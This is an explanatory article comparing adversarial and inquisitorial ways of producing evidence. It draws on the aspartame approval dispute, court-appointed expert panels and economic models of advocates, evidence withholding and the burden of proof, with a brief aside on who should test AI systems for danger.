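# Adversarial and inquisitorial procedures for producing evidence

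## Who gathers the evidence, who presents it and who decides

Adversarial and inquisitorial procedures are two ways of getting evidence to someone who must rule on a question without knowing the facts. In an adversarial procedure, the opposed parties gather and present the evidence, and a decision maker (a court, an arbitrator, a regulator or a board) rules on it. In an inquisitorial procedure, the decision maker gathers the evidence or sends a neutral investigator to do it. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi 2002) traces the distinction to twelfth-century Europe, where it concerned whether a private accuser or the court itself could start a case. In later medieval law it came to concern the judge's role in finding the facts, which is still its main sense. Lawyers mostly apply it to whole legal traditions, calling the common-law courts of the United States and England adversarial and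 the civil-law courts of France and Germany inquisitorial. Economists use it more loosely, for contests over facts in which evidence takes effort or money to find and the people who find it may care about the result.

### The aspartame dispute

The dispute over the sweetener aspartame went through both kinds of procedure. In July 1974 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aspartame for dry foods, relying on studies that its maker, G.D. Searle, had run or commissioned. John Olney, a medical researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, and James Turner, who later represented the Community Nutrition Institute, objected and asked for a hearing. *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a review by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes what followed.

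The three-day hearing took place in January 1980 before a board of three university scientists. Searle, the objectors and the FDA's food-safety staff each presented evidence, and the staff mostly sided with Searle. While preparing, Olney had gone through the FDA's files of Searle's own experiments and counted 12 brain tumours among 320 rats fed aspartame and none among 120 rats that were not. Searle and the FDA staff answered that the tumours did not increase with the dose. The board accepted that aspartame would not cause brain damage, but it thought the rat studies had not ruled out brain tumours, and in October 1980 it revoked the approval. When the objectors asked the board to examine how well Searle had conducted the experiments, it declined to undertake "a retrospective quality inspection".

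Investigators had already dealt with that question. In 1975 an FDA task force had found quality control in Searle's animal studies so poor that the agency kept aspartame off the market. An FDA team then checked three aspartame studies, and a consortium of university pathologists checked twelve more. The pathologists re-examined 39,000 tissue sections from 4,900 animals, without knowing which animals had eaten aspartame, and compared their diagnoses with Searle's. They reported few if any discrepancies that would change a final figure by more than 5 percent. The objectors had suggested three of the fifteen studies, but the investigators examined them. When Searle had comments on the pathologists' report, the pathologists told it to send them to the FDA. Based on the two checks, the FDA declared the studies fit to use and let the hearing go ahead.

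The pathologists checked whether Searle's reports matched its raw data, while the board considered what the data showed about safety, so comparing their results does not test one procedure against the other. In July 1981 the FDA commissioner overruled the board and reinstated the approval, citing mistakes in its analysis. The board believed that two rats had died of tumours at 8 and 16 weeks of age, but they had lived to about 69 and 76 weeks. Three of the five advisers who examined the tumour question for the commissioner still did not think that Searle's studies settled it.

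### Searching, presenting, deciding

A cleaner comparison would apply each procedure, in its pure form, to the question of whether aspartame is safe to sell. In the adversarial version, Searle and Olney each gather evidence and choose what to present, and the board rules on the two cases. In the inquisitorial version, the FDA has its own scientists run the rat studies, and the commissioner rules on their report.

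Producing evidence for a decision involves three jobs: searching, presenting and deciding. Whoever searches has to pay for tests, read files, question witnesses and, at some point, stop. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) uses two stages, the provision of information and the decision. The first stage is split here into searching and presenting because a party can find something, such as a tumour, and not disclose it. In the adversarial procedure, each party searches and presents, and the decision maker only decides. The inquisitorial procedure takes the search away from the parties. If the decision maker searches in person, they do all three jobs. Nobody is then in a position to hide a finding from the decision maker, but nobody has much reason to check how hard the decision maker looked.

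An advocate is someone rewarded for the success of one side only, such as a lawyer whose fee depends on winning. A neutral investigator searches for evidence on both sides and has no stake in who wins. Neutrality can be a matter of degree. Searle paid for the pathologists' work under a contract meant to keep both Searle and the FDA from influencing it, but it is open to question how much such a clause achieves. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, whom Parisi quotes, complained that advocates light up a case with "two narrow beams of light", leaving common ground and neutral information in the dark.

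### Mixed systems

No country uses either procedure in its pure form. Parisi treats the difference as a matter of degree, measured by the weight a court gives to evidence the judge has obtained. Other writers on procedure report that common-law judges may start their own inquiries but seldom do, and that civil-law judges depend heavily on the parties for evidence.

In the American litigation over silicone breast implants, a common-law judge borrowed from the inquisitorial model by appointing neutral experts. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama was managing the pretrial stage of some 27,000 lawsuits, in which the two sides' experts disagreed about whether implants cause disease of the immune system and connective tissue. US federal courts have both inherent and express authority to make such appointments, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body. Pointer chose an epidemiologist,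 an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims* (1997) reports that the panel listened for three days to experts from both sides. According to California Healthline's *Silicone Implants*, the panel found no link to disease but did not rule out that later studies might find one.

Adversarial procedure continued alongside the panel. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) reports that lawyers questioned the four scientists on videotape for use at trials in federal courts across the country. The parties could also call their own experts, a right that the rule on court-appointed experts expressly preserves.

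*The German Advantage Revisited* (1998) sets out the American scholar John Langbein's view that judges in Germany, a civil-law country, investigate the facts themselves, over as many hearings as they need. Counsel still argue for their clients, propose lines of inquiry, nominate witnesses and add to the judge's questioning, so the judge's investigation largely follows their leads. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) go further in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, calling it "fundamentally flawed" to conclude that inquisitorial gathering of facts and evidence distinguishes Continental civil courts from American ones. For most purposes, it is safer to ask who gathers, presents and decides on a given piece of evidence than to rely on the court's legal family.

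| Procedure | Who searches | Who presents | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, pure form | Each party, for its own side | Each party | A decision maker who takes no part in the search |
| Inquisitorial, pure form | The decision maker or a neutral investigator | The investigator, if there is one | The decision maker |
| US breast-implant cases | The parties' experts and the court's panel | The parties and the panel | Judge or jury |
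| German civil court, on Langbein's view | The judge, with leads from counsel | Counsel, who name witnesses and argue the case | The judge |

### What a party can do to the evidence

Much depends on how far a party can tamper with the evidence it finds. A party may withhold a true but unwelcome finding, or it may falsify evidence by distorting or forging it. Hard evidence is evidence that a party can withhold but not forge. Falsification usually gets harder as the distortion grows. A small exaggeration may need only a willing expert, while a large one may need a set of fake records.

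*From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how users can mislead the volunteer moderators who rule on harassment complaints on the chat platform Discord. A user who complains can share only part of a private conversation, or fake a screenshot by copying someone else's name and picture. FDA investigators found records at Searle that raised similar concerns about studies of two drugs. For one drug, Searle had submitted an incomplete count of tumours in the treated animals; for the other, certain tumour types in the raw data had changed without explanation. A grand jury investigated the drug studies, but Searle was not indicted.

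Somebody usually has to make evidence hard, that is, difficult to misreport. The pathologists' re-reading of the aspartame slides did roughly that, since a company can hardly misreport a slide that outsiders have examined. It could do less about withholding, because nobody can re-read a missing slide. The pathologists' report recorded missing slides, which worried some of the commissioner's advisers.

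Economic models differ in what they allow the parties to do with evidence. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, assume that litigants show credible evidence selectively, while Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let them misrepresent it at a cost. Froeb and colleagues assume that everyone has the same facts and that the parties compete over what the facts mean. That last assumption fits part of the aspartame hearing rather well, because the board and the FDA staff disagreed about how to analyse data that nobody had hidden or falsified. In the rat study that troubled the board most, the four groups fed aspartame had 4, 1, 5 and 2 brain tumours, in order of increasing dose. The board pooled the two lower-dose groups and the two higher-dose groups, got rates of 3.1 and 4.3 percent, and saw a possible effect of dose. The FDA staff objected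 that analysts must keep to the groups the study's designers chose, because each extra way of dividing the data adds a chance of a false alarm.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. US food law required a reasonable certainty that aspartame was harmless. The board found that the studies had not excluded the possibility that aspartame caused tumours, without finding that it did, so the maker lost. If the objectors had carried the burden, aspartame would have stayed approved on the same evidence. Courts usually put the burden on the person who brings the complaint. Daughety and Reinganum repeat an example from the judge and scholar Richard Posner, in which a bus injures someone who can show only that the defendant company runs 80 percent of the buses on the route. Without further evidence the victim loses, although the company is probably responsible.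 The rule discourages people from suing on only a favourable statistic.

### How to compare procedures

Comparing procedures requires measuring the direction of their errors as well as how often they occur. Suppose that a regulator rules on 100 products, of which 50 are dangerous. Under one procedure it clears 10 dangerous products and bans 10 safe ones. Under another it clears 20 dangerous products and bans no safe ones. Both procedures produce 20 mistakes, but every mistake under the second favours the maker. If a dangerous product on sale does more damage than a safe one kept off the market, the second procedure is worse. Froeb and colleagues define bias as the gap between the court's decision and the most likely reading of the evidence. Daughety and Reinganum find that a rule can favour one side even when it treats both sides' evidence alike.

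The search also takes money and time. Hooper and colleagues record that Pointer's panel took three years and cost about $1 million, plus more than $1 million for lawyers to represent the scientists. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones used four scientific advisers in about 70 implant cases, and they finished in roughly four months for about $76,000. Pointer's panel nevertheless cost less per lawsuit, at something over $70 against nearly $1,100 in Oregon. Neither figure includes what the parties spent on their own experts. With aspartame, the delay may have mattered more than the fees, since seven years passed between the first approval and the reinstatement, and consumers went without the product whether or not the doubts had substance.

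These yardsticks conflict, so Parisi looks for the mixture of the two procedures that maximizes the benefit of truthful decisions minus what the parties and the courts spend. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats the central difficulty as a trade-off between the parties' greater knowledge and an ideal investigator's neutrality, and neither advantage always prevails in its model.

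The developer of an AI system is in a position similar to Searle's, since it knows more about the system than anyone else and gains from releasing it. Should evidence that the system is dangerous be gathered by the developer, by an opponent with a reason to find fault, or by an investigator with no stake in the answer?

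## Why a searcher works harder for one side than for two

One argument for letting opponents gather the evidence concerns only effort. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider searchers whose pay depends on the decision that follows. Getting one such searcher to look for evidence on both sides is expensive and sometimes impossible, because evidence found for one side can cancel evidence found for the other. Hiring two people and giving each of them one side avoids the problem, even if neither is cleverer or better informed than a neutral investigator. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives an early version based on joint work with Dewatripont, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model before extending it.

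### Two causes and three decisions

Suppose a regulator is reviewing the permitted dose of a drug. It can lower the dose (decision A), raise it (decision B) or leave it alone (the status quo). The drug may have a serious side effect at the present dose, which would be a reason to lower it. Patients may do much better on a higher dose, which would be a reason to raise it. Each of these facts holds with probability α, independently of the other. If only one holds, the regulator should change the dose accordingly. If both hold or neither does, it should leave the dose alone.

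The regulator does not know the facts and has to hire someone to search for evidence. Searching for evidence on one cause takes time and effort that the searcher values at K, and the regulator cannot check whether the searcher made the effort. If the fact holds, a search finds proof of it with probability q. If the fact does not hold, there is nothing to find. A search therefore succeeds with probability x = αq, where α is the probability that the fact holds. With α = 0.5 and q = 0.6, for instance, x is 0.3. Nobody can forge the evidence or, for now, withhold it.

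The regulator changes the dose when it has evidence for one cause and none for the other. With evidence for both, or for neither, it keeps the status quo. This rule is sensible as long as mistaken changes are not far worse than mistaken inaction. A failed search lowers the chance that a fact holds from α to α(1−q)/(1−αq), or from 50 to about 29 percent in the example. So if the regulator has proof of the side effect and a search has found no evidence for a higher dose, lowering the dose is right with a probability of about 71 percent. Lowering it is the better choice unless a mistaken change does more than two and a half times as much harm as a mistaken failure to change.

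The crucial assumption is that the regulator can offer only decision-based rewards, which depend on what it decides and not on the evidence itself. It can promise a searcher one sum for lowering the dose, another for raising the dose and a third for doing nothing. The sums cannot be negative, so the regulator cannot fine a searcher who returns without evidence. Searchers care only about their average pay minus the cost of their effort, and any pay above that cost is a rent.

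### The price of two advocates and of one investigator

Take two advocates first. The advocate for a lower dose receives w if the regulator lowers it and nothing otherwise. If she does not search, the regulator never lowers the dose and she earns nothing. If both advocates search, she wins when she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens with probability x(1−x). She will search if x(1−x)w is at least K, so the smallest reward that works is

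w = K/[x(1−x)].

Her expected pay is then K, the cost of her search, so she earns no rent. With x = 0.3 and K = 1, she wins 21 percent of the time and receives 4.76 when she does, which averages to 1. The advocate for a higher dose is in the same position, so the regulator pays the two of them 2 on average.

Now suppose that one neutral investigator covers both causes. He receives w if the dose changes in either direction and nothing if it stays where it is. He has no stake in which side wins, but he does have a stake in one of them winning. He can do three things:

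- If he does not search, he gets 0.
- If he searches for one cause only, he gets xw − K.
- If he searches for both, he gets 2x(1−x)w − 2K, because the dose changes only if exactly one search succeeds.

Searching for both causes has to pay at least as well as searching for one. The extra search raises the chance of a change from x to 2x(1−x), an increase of x(1−2x), and it costs K. The reward must therefore be at least

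w = K/[x(1−2x)].

The investigator's expected pay is 2K(1−x)/(1−2x), of which 2K covers the cost of searching and 2Kx/(1−2x) is rent. With x = 0.3 and K = 1, the reward is 8.33 and the dose changes 42 percent of the time, so his average pay is 3.5, including 1.5 of rent. The regulator pays 75 percent more than it would pay two advocates for the same evidence.

Two opposed pieces of evidence produce the same decision as no evidence, so an investigator who has worked hard and found both earns as much as one who did not search. The regulator cannot solve this by paying for the status quo, since that would also reward an investigator who did not search. Paying more for one decision than for the other does not help either. A larger reward for a lower dose gives the investigator more reason to look for side effects, but it also gives him more to lose from finding evidence on the other side.

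The table shows what happens as searches become more likely to succeed, with K = 1 throughout.

| Chance that a search succeeds (x) | Chance of a change after one search | Chance of a change after two searches | Expected pay of two advocates | Expected pay of one investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 32% | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 42% | 2 | 3.50 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 48% | 2 | 6.00 |
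| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 2 | No reward is large enough |
| 0.6 | 60% | 48% | 2 | No reward is large enough |

Once x reaches one half, searching for evidence on the other side as well no longer makes a change more likely, and above one half it makes a change less likely, so no reward will get the investigator to search both sides. He becomes harder to motivate as searching becomes more effective. When searches rarely succeed, it is very rare for both to succeed, so one investigator costs little more than two advocates.

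If anything, the calculation favors the investigator, because he commits to both searches before seeing either result. If he could see the first result, he would stop as soon as he found something, because the change in dose, and his reward, would be at risk only if he kept looking.

### Where the advantage is fragile

The comparison also assumes that the investigator bears the full cost of each search, although someone who has already pulled the files for one cause may need little extra work to check them for the other. Suppose that a search for either cause alone costs 1 but that adding the other costs only c. For x = 0.3, the investigator's expected pay then falls to 3.5c or 1 + c, whichever is larger, and he costs less than two advocates if c is below about 0.57. The pathologists who re-read the aspartame slides probably needed little extra work to look for both kinds of error, since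 the same look at a slide could reveal a tumour that Searle had missed or rule out one that it had reported.

Using two advocates also works only if they don't collude. If the two in the example secretly agree that only one of them will search and that they will share the proceeds, they pay 1 for a 30 percent chance of 4.76. They gain 0.43 on average, whereas they would only break even if they competed. They are then acting like the single investigator, who also prefers one search to two at that reward. *Collusion and Delegated Expertise* reports a similar reversal in a model of experts who assess a project. Two experts serve their employer better than one does if nobody colludes, but worse if the experts can collude with each other and with the employer.

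Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision maker commit to payments that depend on the outcome. In many disputes, however, the decision maker does not set the rewards. Searle's reward for winning was the profit from selling aspartame, and no regulator chose its size.

One side's outside stake can easily be too small to make it search. With x = 0.3 and K = 1, a party that values winning at 4 would search if it had no opponent, since a 30 percent chance of 4 is worth 1.2, which is more than K. If an opponent is also searching, the party's chance of winning drops to 21 percent, which is worth only 0.84, so it gives up. A wealthy company that is certain to search can therefore discourage a poorer objector from searching. The model is a good argument for opposed parties when both have stakes large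 enough to make searching worthwhile, but a much weaker one for a contest between a company with a fortune at stake and a critic with none.

### Paying for the evidence itself

Two advocates have no advantage over one agent if the regulator can pay directly for evidence. Tirole notes that one agent does as well as two when promised a bounty of K/x for each piece of evidence. In the example the bounty is 3.33, and each search has a 30 percent chance of earning it, so the expected payment just covers the search's cost of 1. The investigator receives both bounties even if the two findings point in opposite directions and the dose stays the same. The total expected cost is 2, as with two advocates, and the scheme still works when x is above one half.

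Much therefore depends on whether anyone can write such a contract. Tirole doubts it because information is hard to describe in advance. A client can promise a lawyer a share of the damages, but would struggle to define a good argument that the lawyer has not yet thought of. He adds that voters tend to judge politicians by what they obtained, and that a minister's survival often depends on how well the ministry's cause did. More precisely, Beniers and colleagues assume that the decision maker can see the evidence but cannot prove to an outsider, such as a court enforcing the contract, that the searcher supplied it.

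The aspartame dispute gives this some support. A contract offering Olney a bounty for evidence that aspartame causes brain tumours would have had to define what counted as evidence, but Olney and the FDA's staff drew opposite conclusions from the same tumour counts. A dispute over the bounty would have reopened the question the hearing was supposed to settle. By contrast, the board's decision to revoke the approval was a matter of record.

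Plenty of evidence is easier to define, though. A regulator can specify a reproducible fault in a machine, or a document that contradicts sworn testimony, before anyone has found one. Tirole also concedes that he overstates the case for rewards based on the decision, since people close to a decision remember who argued well, even on the losing side. An investigator who hopes to be hired again may therefore gain something from finding evidence on both sides. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim 2014) lets contracts depend on the information provided as well as on the decision, and still finds partisan agents cheaper than impartial ones, so the case for partisans may not rest entirely on contracts that reward only the decision.

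### When searchers can hide what they find

So far, everything the searchers find has reached the regulator. If the single investigator can hide evidence, he will do so when he finds both proof of the side effect and proof that a higher dose works better. He throws one of them away and collects the reward he gets when the regulator makes a change.

An investigator who can hide an awkward finding is more willing to search for both causes, as Tirole mentions in a footnote. His extra search pays off when the other search has failed, which happens with probability 1−x. A reward of K/[x(1−x)], the same as for an advocate, is then enough to make him search for both, even when x is above one half. With x = 0.3, he has something to show 51 percent of the time and costs 2.43 on average, compared with 3.5 when he has to disclose everything.

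The regulator makes worse decisions as a result. In 9 of every 100 cases the investigator finds both pieces of evidence and shows only one, so the dose changes when it should not. If he is equally likely to show either piece, a change based on his evidence is right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when he cannot hide anything.

In the basic model, each advocate looks only for evidence that helps her, so she has nothing to hide. Tirole relaxes this assumption by letting an advocate come across evidence for the other side, as when an environment ministry discovers that pollution is expensive to curb. She will not report it, and if her opponent has not found the same evidence independently, the decision maker may wrongly keep the status quo. An impartial agent would have at least some incentive to report the discovery.

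Herlem (2017), in *Three Stories on Influence*, describes a company that kept unfavourable evidence to itself. The FDA approved Merck's anti-inflammatory drug rofecoxib in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 over concerns that it raised the risk of heart problems, after doctors had prescribed it to around 80 million people. Evidence from the lawsuits that followed showed that Merck had withheld information about the drug's risks from health authorities. An opposing advocate would have helped only by finding that information some other way.

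Advocates who hide evidence therefore tend to leave the decision maker with the status quo too often, a problem Tirole calls a "lack of decisiveness". A single investigator who hides evidence tends instead to push for change too often, because change is how he proves that he has been working. Which is worse depends on whether keeping a bad policy does more harm than replacing a good one.

Herlem also compares two advocates with a single partisan who reports on both aspects of a decision, and allows one aspect to be more uncertain than the other. This imbalance biases the decision with two advocates, but they still do better than the single partisan when the imbalance is large enough.

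### Taking turns

Opposed parties often search one after the other. In most European countries, according to Beniers and colleagues, spending ministries first make the case for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut them. To see why searching in turn might be a good idea, Beniers and colleagues give the searchers two periods instead of one and let everyone see what was found in the first before the second begins.

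When both advocates search at the same time, an early discovery by one discourages the other. Suppose the advocate for a lower dose finds proof of the side effect in the first period. Her opponent can now, at best, pull the decision back to the status quo, and he will stop looking if he earns nothing for that. To keep him searching, the regulator has to pay each advocate something for the status quo and twice as much for an outright win, so that each step in an advocate's direction earns the same amount. But an advocate can then collect money for the status quo without searching, so the regulator must leave her a rent to make searching the better option.

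The searcher earns a further rent because a search that has failed once is less likely to succeed the next time. With α = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the chance of success falls from 30 percent in the first period to about 17 percent in the second. If the reward is large enough to justify the second attempt, a searcher who succeeds at the first receives more than that attempt required.

If the advocates search in turn, the regulator no longer has to pay for idleness, because it can set the second advocate's reward after seeing the result of the first one's search. If the first advocate found evidence, the regulator offers her opponent K/x for restoring the status quo. If she found nothing, it offers him K/x for winning outright. Either way he gets paid only if he finds something, so paying him for the decision is the same as paying him for the evidence.

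The formulas of Beniers and colleagues give the following costs for the example, again with K = 1.

| Arrangement | Periods needed | Chance of finding evidence for a given cause | Expected pay of both advocates | Rent included in that pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both search in the same two periods | 2 | 42% | 11.67 | 8.27 |
| They take turns, one period each | 2 | 30% | 2.00 | 0 |
| They take turns, two periods each | 4 | 42% | 4.90 | 1.50 |

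Having the advocates search in turn saves a great deal of money, but it makes the search either less thorough or slower. Beniers and colleagues show that letting both search at once, with a new contract offered halfway through if one of them has found something, backfires because both put off searching until the second period. Hiring a third person to search after an early discovery would avoid this problem.

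Taking turns matters even more when there are only two possible decisions, as when a regulator must either withdraw a drug or leave it on the market. Suppose the regulator withdraws the drug only if it has evidence of harm and no offsetting evidence of benefit. The drug's defender then wins 70 percent of the time without searching, because the challenger's search usually fails. Searching at the same time as the challenger raises that figure to 79 percent. The search costs the defender 1, so the regulator has to offer 11.1 for a win to make the gain of 9 percentage points worthwhile. The defender's expected pay is then 8.78, nearly all of it rent. If the defender waits until the challenger has found something, a reward of 3.33 is enough, and the defender has to search only 30 percent of the time. The expected cost of the whole procedure drops from 9.78 to 1.30.

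Beniers and colleagues make the same point about search costs more generally, arguing that when a decision is yes-or-no, someone inclined towards the status quo should hear the case for change before asking anyone to look for the case against. Two advocates who search at the same time therefore earn no rents only if there is a middle option between them, which many safety decisions lack.

### An adviser who disagrees

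People also search for evidence because they think the decision maker is wrong. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who receives no reward for any decision and shares the decision maker's goal of a decision as close as possible to the truth. The two differ only in what they believe beforehand. This model may describe an objector such as Olney better than a model of fees does.

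Suppose the decision maker's best guess of the right dose is 0 on some scale and the adviser's is 1. Each regards their own guess as uncertain, with a variance of 1. The adviser can make an effort to obtain a study, which measures the right dose with an error that also has a variance of 1. Both count the harm from a wrong dose as the square of its distance from the right one.

Without a study, the decision maker chooses 0. The adviser then expects a loss of 2, of which 1 comes from uncertainty about the right dose and 1 from what he sees as the decision maker's mistake. With a study, each gives equal weight to the study and to their own earlier guess, so their disagreement shrinks from 1 to 0.5. The adviser's expected loss falls to 0.75, with 0.5 from the remaining uncertainty and 0.25 from the remaining disagreement. The study is therefore worth 1.25 to him. It would be worth only 0.5 to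 an adviser who agreed with the decision maker, because he would gain only from the reduced uncertainty. The adviser who disagrees will therefore work harder to get the study.

These figures assume that the decision maker sees the study whatever it finds. If the adviser can withhold it, disagreement has a drawback, because an adviser who favours a higher dose will suppress results that are moderately unfavourable to his view. He will disclose very unfavourable results, because they change his own mind so much that he wants the decision maker to act on them. The decision maker expects some suppression and so chooses a lower dose when the adviser reports no result. The adviser wants to avoid this, which gives him another reason to search.

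Che and Kartik prove that a larger difference of opinion between an adviser and a decision maker always leads the adviser to search harder. They also prove that if the adviser's chance of obtaining a study were fixed, the best adviser would be one who agreed with the decision maker and so hid nothing. When that chance depends on his effort, the decision maker does better with an adviser who disagrees at least a little, because for a small disagreement the loss from suppressed studies is negligible compared with the gain in effort. This does not justify choosing the most extreme critic available, because his extra effort may not make up for the studies he hides.

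An advocate may differ from the decision maker in interest but not in opinion. Suppose the adviser shares the decision maker's beliefs but wants the dose to be 1 higher than the right one, perhaps because he sells the drug. He does not expect a study to move the decision in his favour on average. If the decision maker will see the results anyway, the study is worth 0.5 to him, no more than to an adviser with no such interest. If he can withhold the results, he has a further motive to search, because he too wants to avoid the suspicion that falls on an adviser who presents no results.

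Interest and opinion can also reinforce each other. If the seller believes the right dose is 1, the study is worth 2.25 to him. If he believes it is −1, and so expects the evidence to go against his interest, the study is worth only 0.25. On this account, a company that privately suspects its product is unsafe has less reason to test it than a disinterested outsider would.

Che and Kartik also consider a decision maker who lets the adviser decide. The adviser can then act on his own opinion without persuading anyone, so the value of the study to him falls from 1.25 to 0.5. An inquisitorial decision maker who searches personally has the same weak motive, because he has nobody else to convince.

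## What a decision maker learns when both sides fall silent

Once the search for evidence is over, the decision maker has to rule on whatever the parties choose to show. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need to know the subject beforehand or to see through the parties' tactics.

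### When both parties know everything

Suppose that Searle and Olney each hold every study of aspartame, that neither can forge one, and that handing one over costs almost nothing. If the studies the board has seen would lead it to approve a product that it would ban after reading them all, Olney can prevent this by producing the rest. Searle can do the same if the board is about to ban a product that it would approve on the full record. The side that a mistake would hurt can always correct it and has a reason to do so. The board will therefore reach the right decision even if it never asks why a study is missing.

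With only one party, the board would have to be more suspicious. Suppose a maker has scored its product's safety from 1 to 10, and everyone knows that it has the score. A maker with a 10 will publish it. A regulator that sees no score can then rule out a 10, so a maker with a 9 does better to publish than to let the regulator assume something lower. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down, until only a maker with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Unravelling depends on the regulator's suspicion, since a regulator that treated a missing score as average would overrate every maker that withheld a below-average one. Milgrom and Roberts find that opposed parties can make such suspicion unnecessary, although in some other settings the decision maker needs both competition and suspicion.

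Both arguments fail once a party may have nothing to show. A regulator can check a study that a manufacturer submits, but it usually cannot check a manufacturer's claim to have no study. Shin (1994) therefore concludes in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* that unravelling "has no force". A manufacturer with a bad result can pass for one with no result, and an opponent can expose it only if he has found the evidence himself. When both sides are silent, the decision maker has to judge how likely it is that each is ignorant rather than hiding something.

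### An arbitrator who reads silence

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, asks which procedure handles this uncertainty better when the decision maker is an arbitrator. To keep the comparison fair, he assumes that an arbitrator who investigates for himself is on average as well informed as the two parties.

*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari 2021) restates the details of Shin's model. All evidence is hard, but either party may know nothing or have only a noisy signal of the truth. The investigating arbitrator gets an informative signal with some probability. The choice is therefore between two pieces of biased information and one piece of unbiased information. Shin finds that the adversarial procedure is strictly better, because the arbitrator can use the burden of proof to learn from contests that look inconclusive. As Shin warned, the result depends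 on the evidence being hard, and Vaccari shows that it can reverse when parties can falsify evidence.

A simplified example shows where the advantage comes from. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The maker wants the regulator to approve it, and an objector wants a ban. In either case, the maker has a 0.9 chance of holding proof of which it is, and the objector has an independent 0.3 chance. Each party shows its proof only if the proof helps its case. Unlike Shin's model, the example has no noisy signals, so each party has either conclusive proof or nothing.

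Out of 100 products, the regulator can expect the following.

| What the regulator sees | Safe products | Dangerous products |
|---|---|---|
| The maker proves that the product is safe | 45 | 0 |
| The objector proves that the product is dangerous | 0 | 15 |
| Neither shows anything | 5 | 35 |

In 40 of the 100 cases, neither side shows anything. Of those 40 products, 35 are dangerous, because the maker of a safe product can nearly always prove that it is safe. Silence from both sides therefore raises the odds that a product is dangerous from even to 7 to 1. The regulator should ban the product whenever both sides are silent, which puts the burden of proof on the maker. It then makes five mistakes in the 100 cases, all of them bans on safe products, for an error rate of 0.05.

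Now suppose the regulator investigates for itself and has a 0.6 chance of finding the proof, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. It also finds nothing in 40 cases out of 100. But it is equally likely to miss either kind of proof, so 20 of those products are safe and 20 are dangerous. Whether it approves or bans all 40, it gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 0.20.

The difference comes entirely from the burden of proof. If the regulator in the contest tossed a coin whenever both sides were silent, it would get 20 of those 40 cases wrong on average, as many as the investigator. If it put the burden on the objector and approved every product that nobody proved dangerous, it would approve 35 dangerous products, so a contest with the burden on the wrong side is considerably worse than an investigation.

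### Who should bear the burden

Let m be the maker's chance of holding proof and n the objector's. If the burden is on the maker, the regulator errs only when the product is safe and the maker cannot prove it, which happens with probability (1−m)/2. If the burden is on the objector, the error rate is (1−n)/2. The burden should fall on the party more likely to hold proof, because that party's silence is less likely to be due to ignorance.

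An investigator who finds the proof with probability q has an error rate of (1−q)/2. This is lower than the error rate of a contest with a well-placed burden only if q is larger than both m and n, the parties' chances of holding proof. If q is the average of m and n, it cannot be larger than both, and it equals them only when the parties are equally well informed. If each party holds proof with probability 0.6, the decision maker learns nothing about who is right when both are silent, and both procedures have an error rate of 0.20.

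Uneven prior odds or stakes can outweigh the difference in information. In the example, the chance that both sides are silent is 0.7 if the product is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe, so silence is seven times as likely when the product is dangerous. The regulator should therefore keep the burden on the maker unless it initially thought the product more than seven times as likely to be safe as dangerous, or unless a wrongful ban does more than seven times as much harm as a wrongful approval.

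Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, derive a similar rule for lawsuits in which the plaintiff already has some evidence. Their model fits a patient who sues a doctor for negligence. Both have a basic file, and each may also have a second file that could change the outcome. In one of their numerical cases, the basic file puts the odds of negligence at about 0.9 to 1. If the two sides are equally likely to have the second file, the patient must produce more evidence or lose. If the doctor has it with a probability of 0.8 and the patient with a probability of 0.6, silence from both sides raises the odds to about 1.2 to 1, and the burden moves to the doctor. In another case, the basic file favours the patient by about 1.7 to 1. But if the patient is more likely than the doctor to have the second file, silence from both sides lowers the odds to just under even,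 and the patient bears the burden.

American courts do something similar when they do not require a litigant to prove facts that only the opponent can know. But they usually put the burden of proof on the complainant, who is often the less informed side.

The "better informed" party here is the one more likely to have proof when its own side is right, which may not be the one that knows more about the subject. Searle knew far more about aspartame than Olney did, but it had the harder claim to prove, because one study can reveal a tumour and no number of studies can quite rule one out. Suppose that makers of safe products could prove them safe only 20 percent of the time, while objectors to dangerous ones could prove the danger 30 percent of the time. Silence would then be slightly more likely if the product was safe than if it was dangerous, so a decision maker concerned only with accuracy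 would put the burden of proof on the objector. A law that put it on the maker would need another justification, such as the greater harm done by a wrongful approval.

### Increasing returns to a party's information

In an earlier version of the paper, Shin (1996) attributes the superiority of the adversarial procedure to "increasing marginal returns" to an interested party's information, meaning that each improvement in what a party knows is worth more than the one before. An investigating arbitrator's information does not have increasing returns.

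In the example, if the objector's chance of having proof stays at 0.6, raising the maker's from 0.4 to 0.5 leaves the error rate at 0.20, because the objector is still the better-informed party and bears the burden of proof. Raising the maker's chance from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the burden to the maker and cuts the error rate to 0.15, and every further increase lowers it more. For an investigator, by contrast, an increase of 0.1 in the chance of finding proof always cuts the error rate by 0.05.

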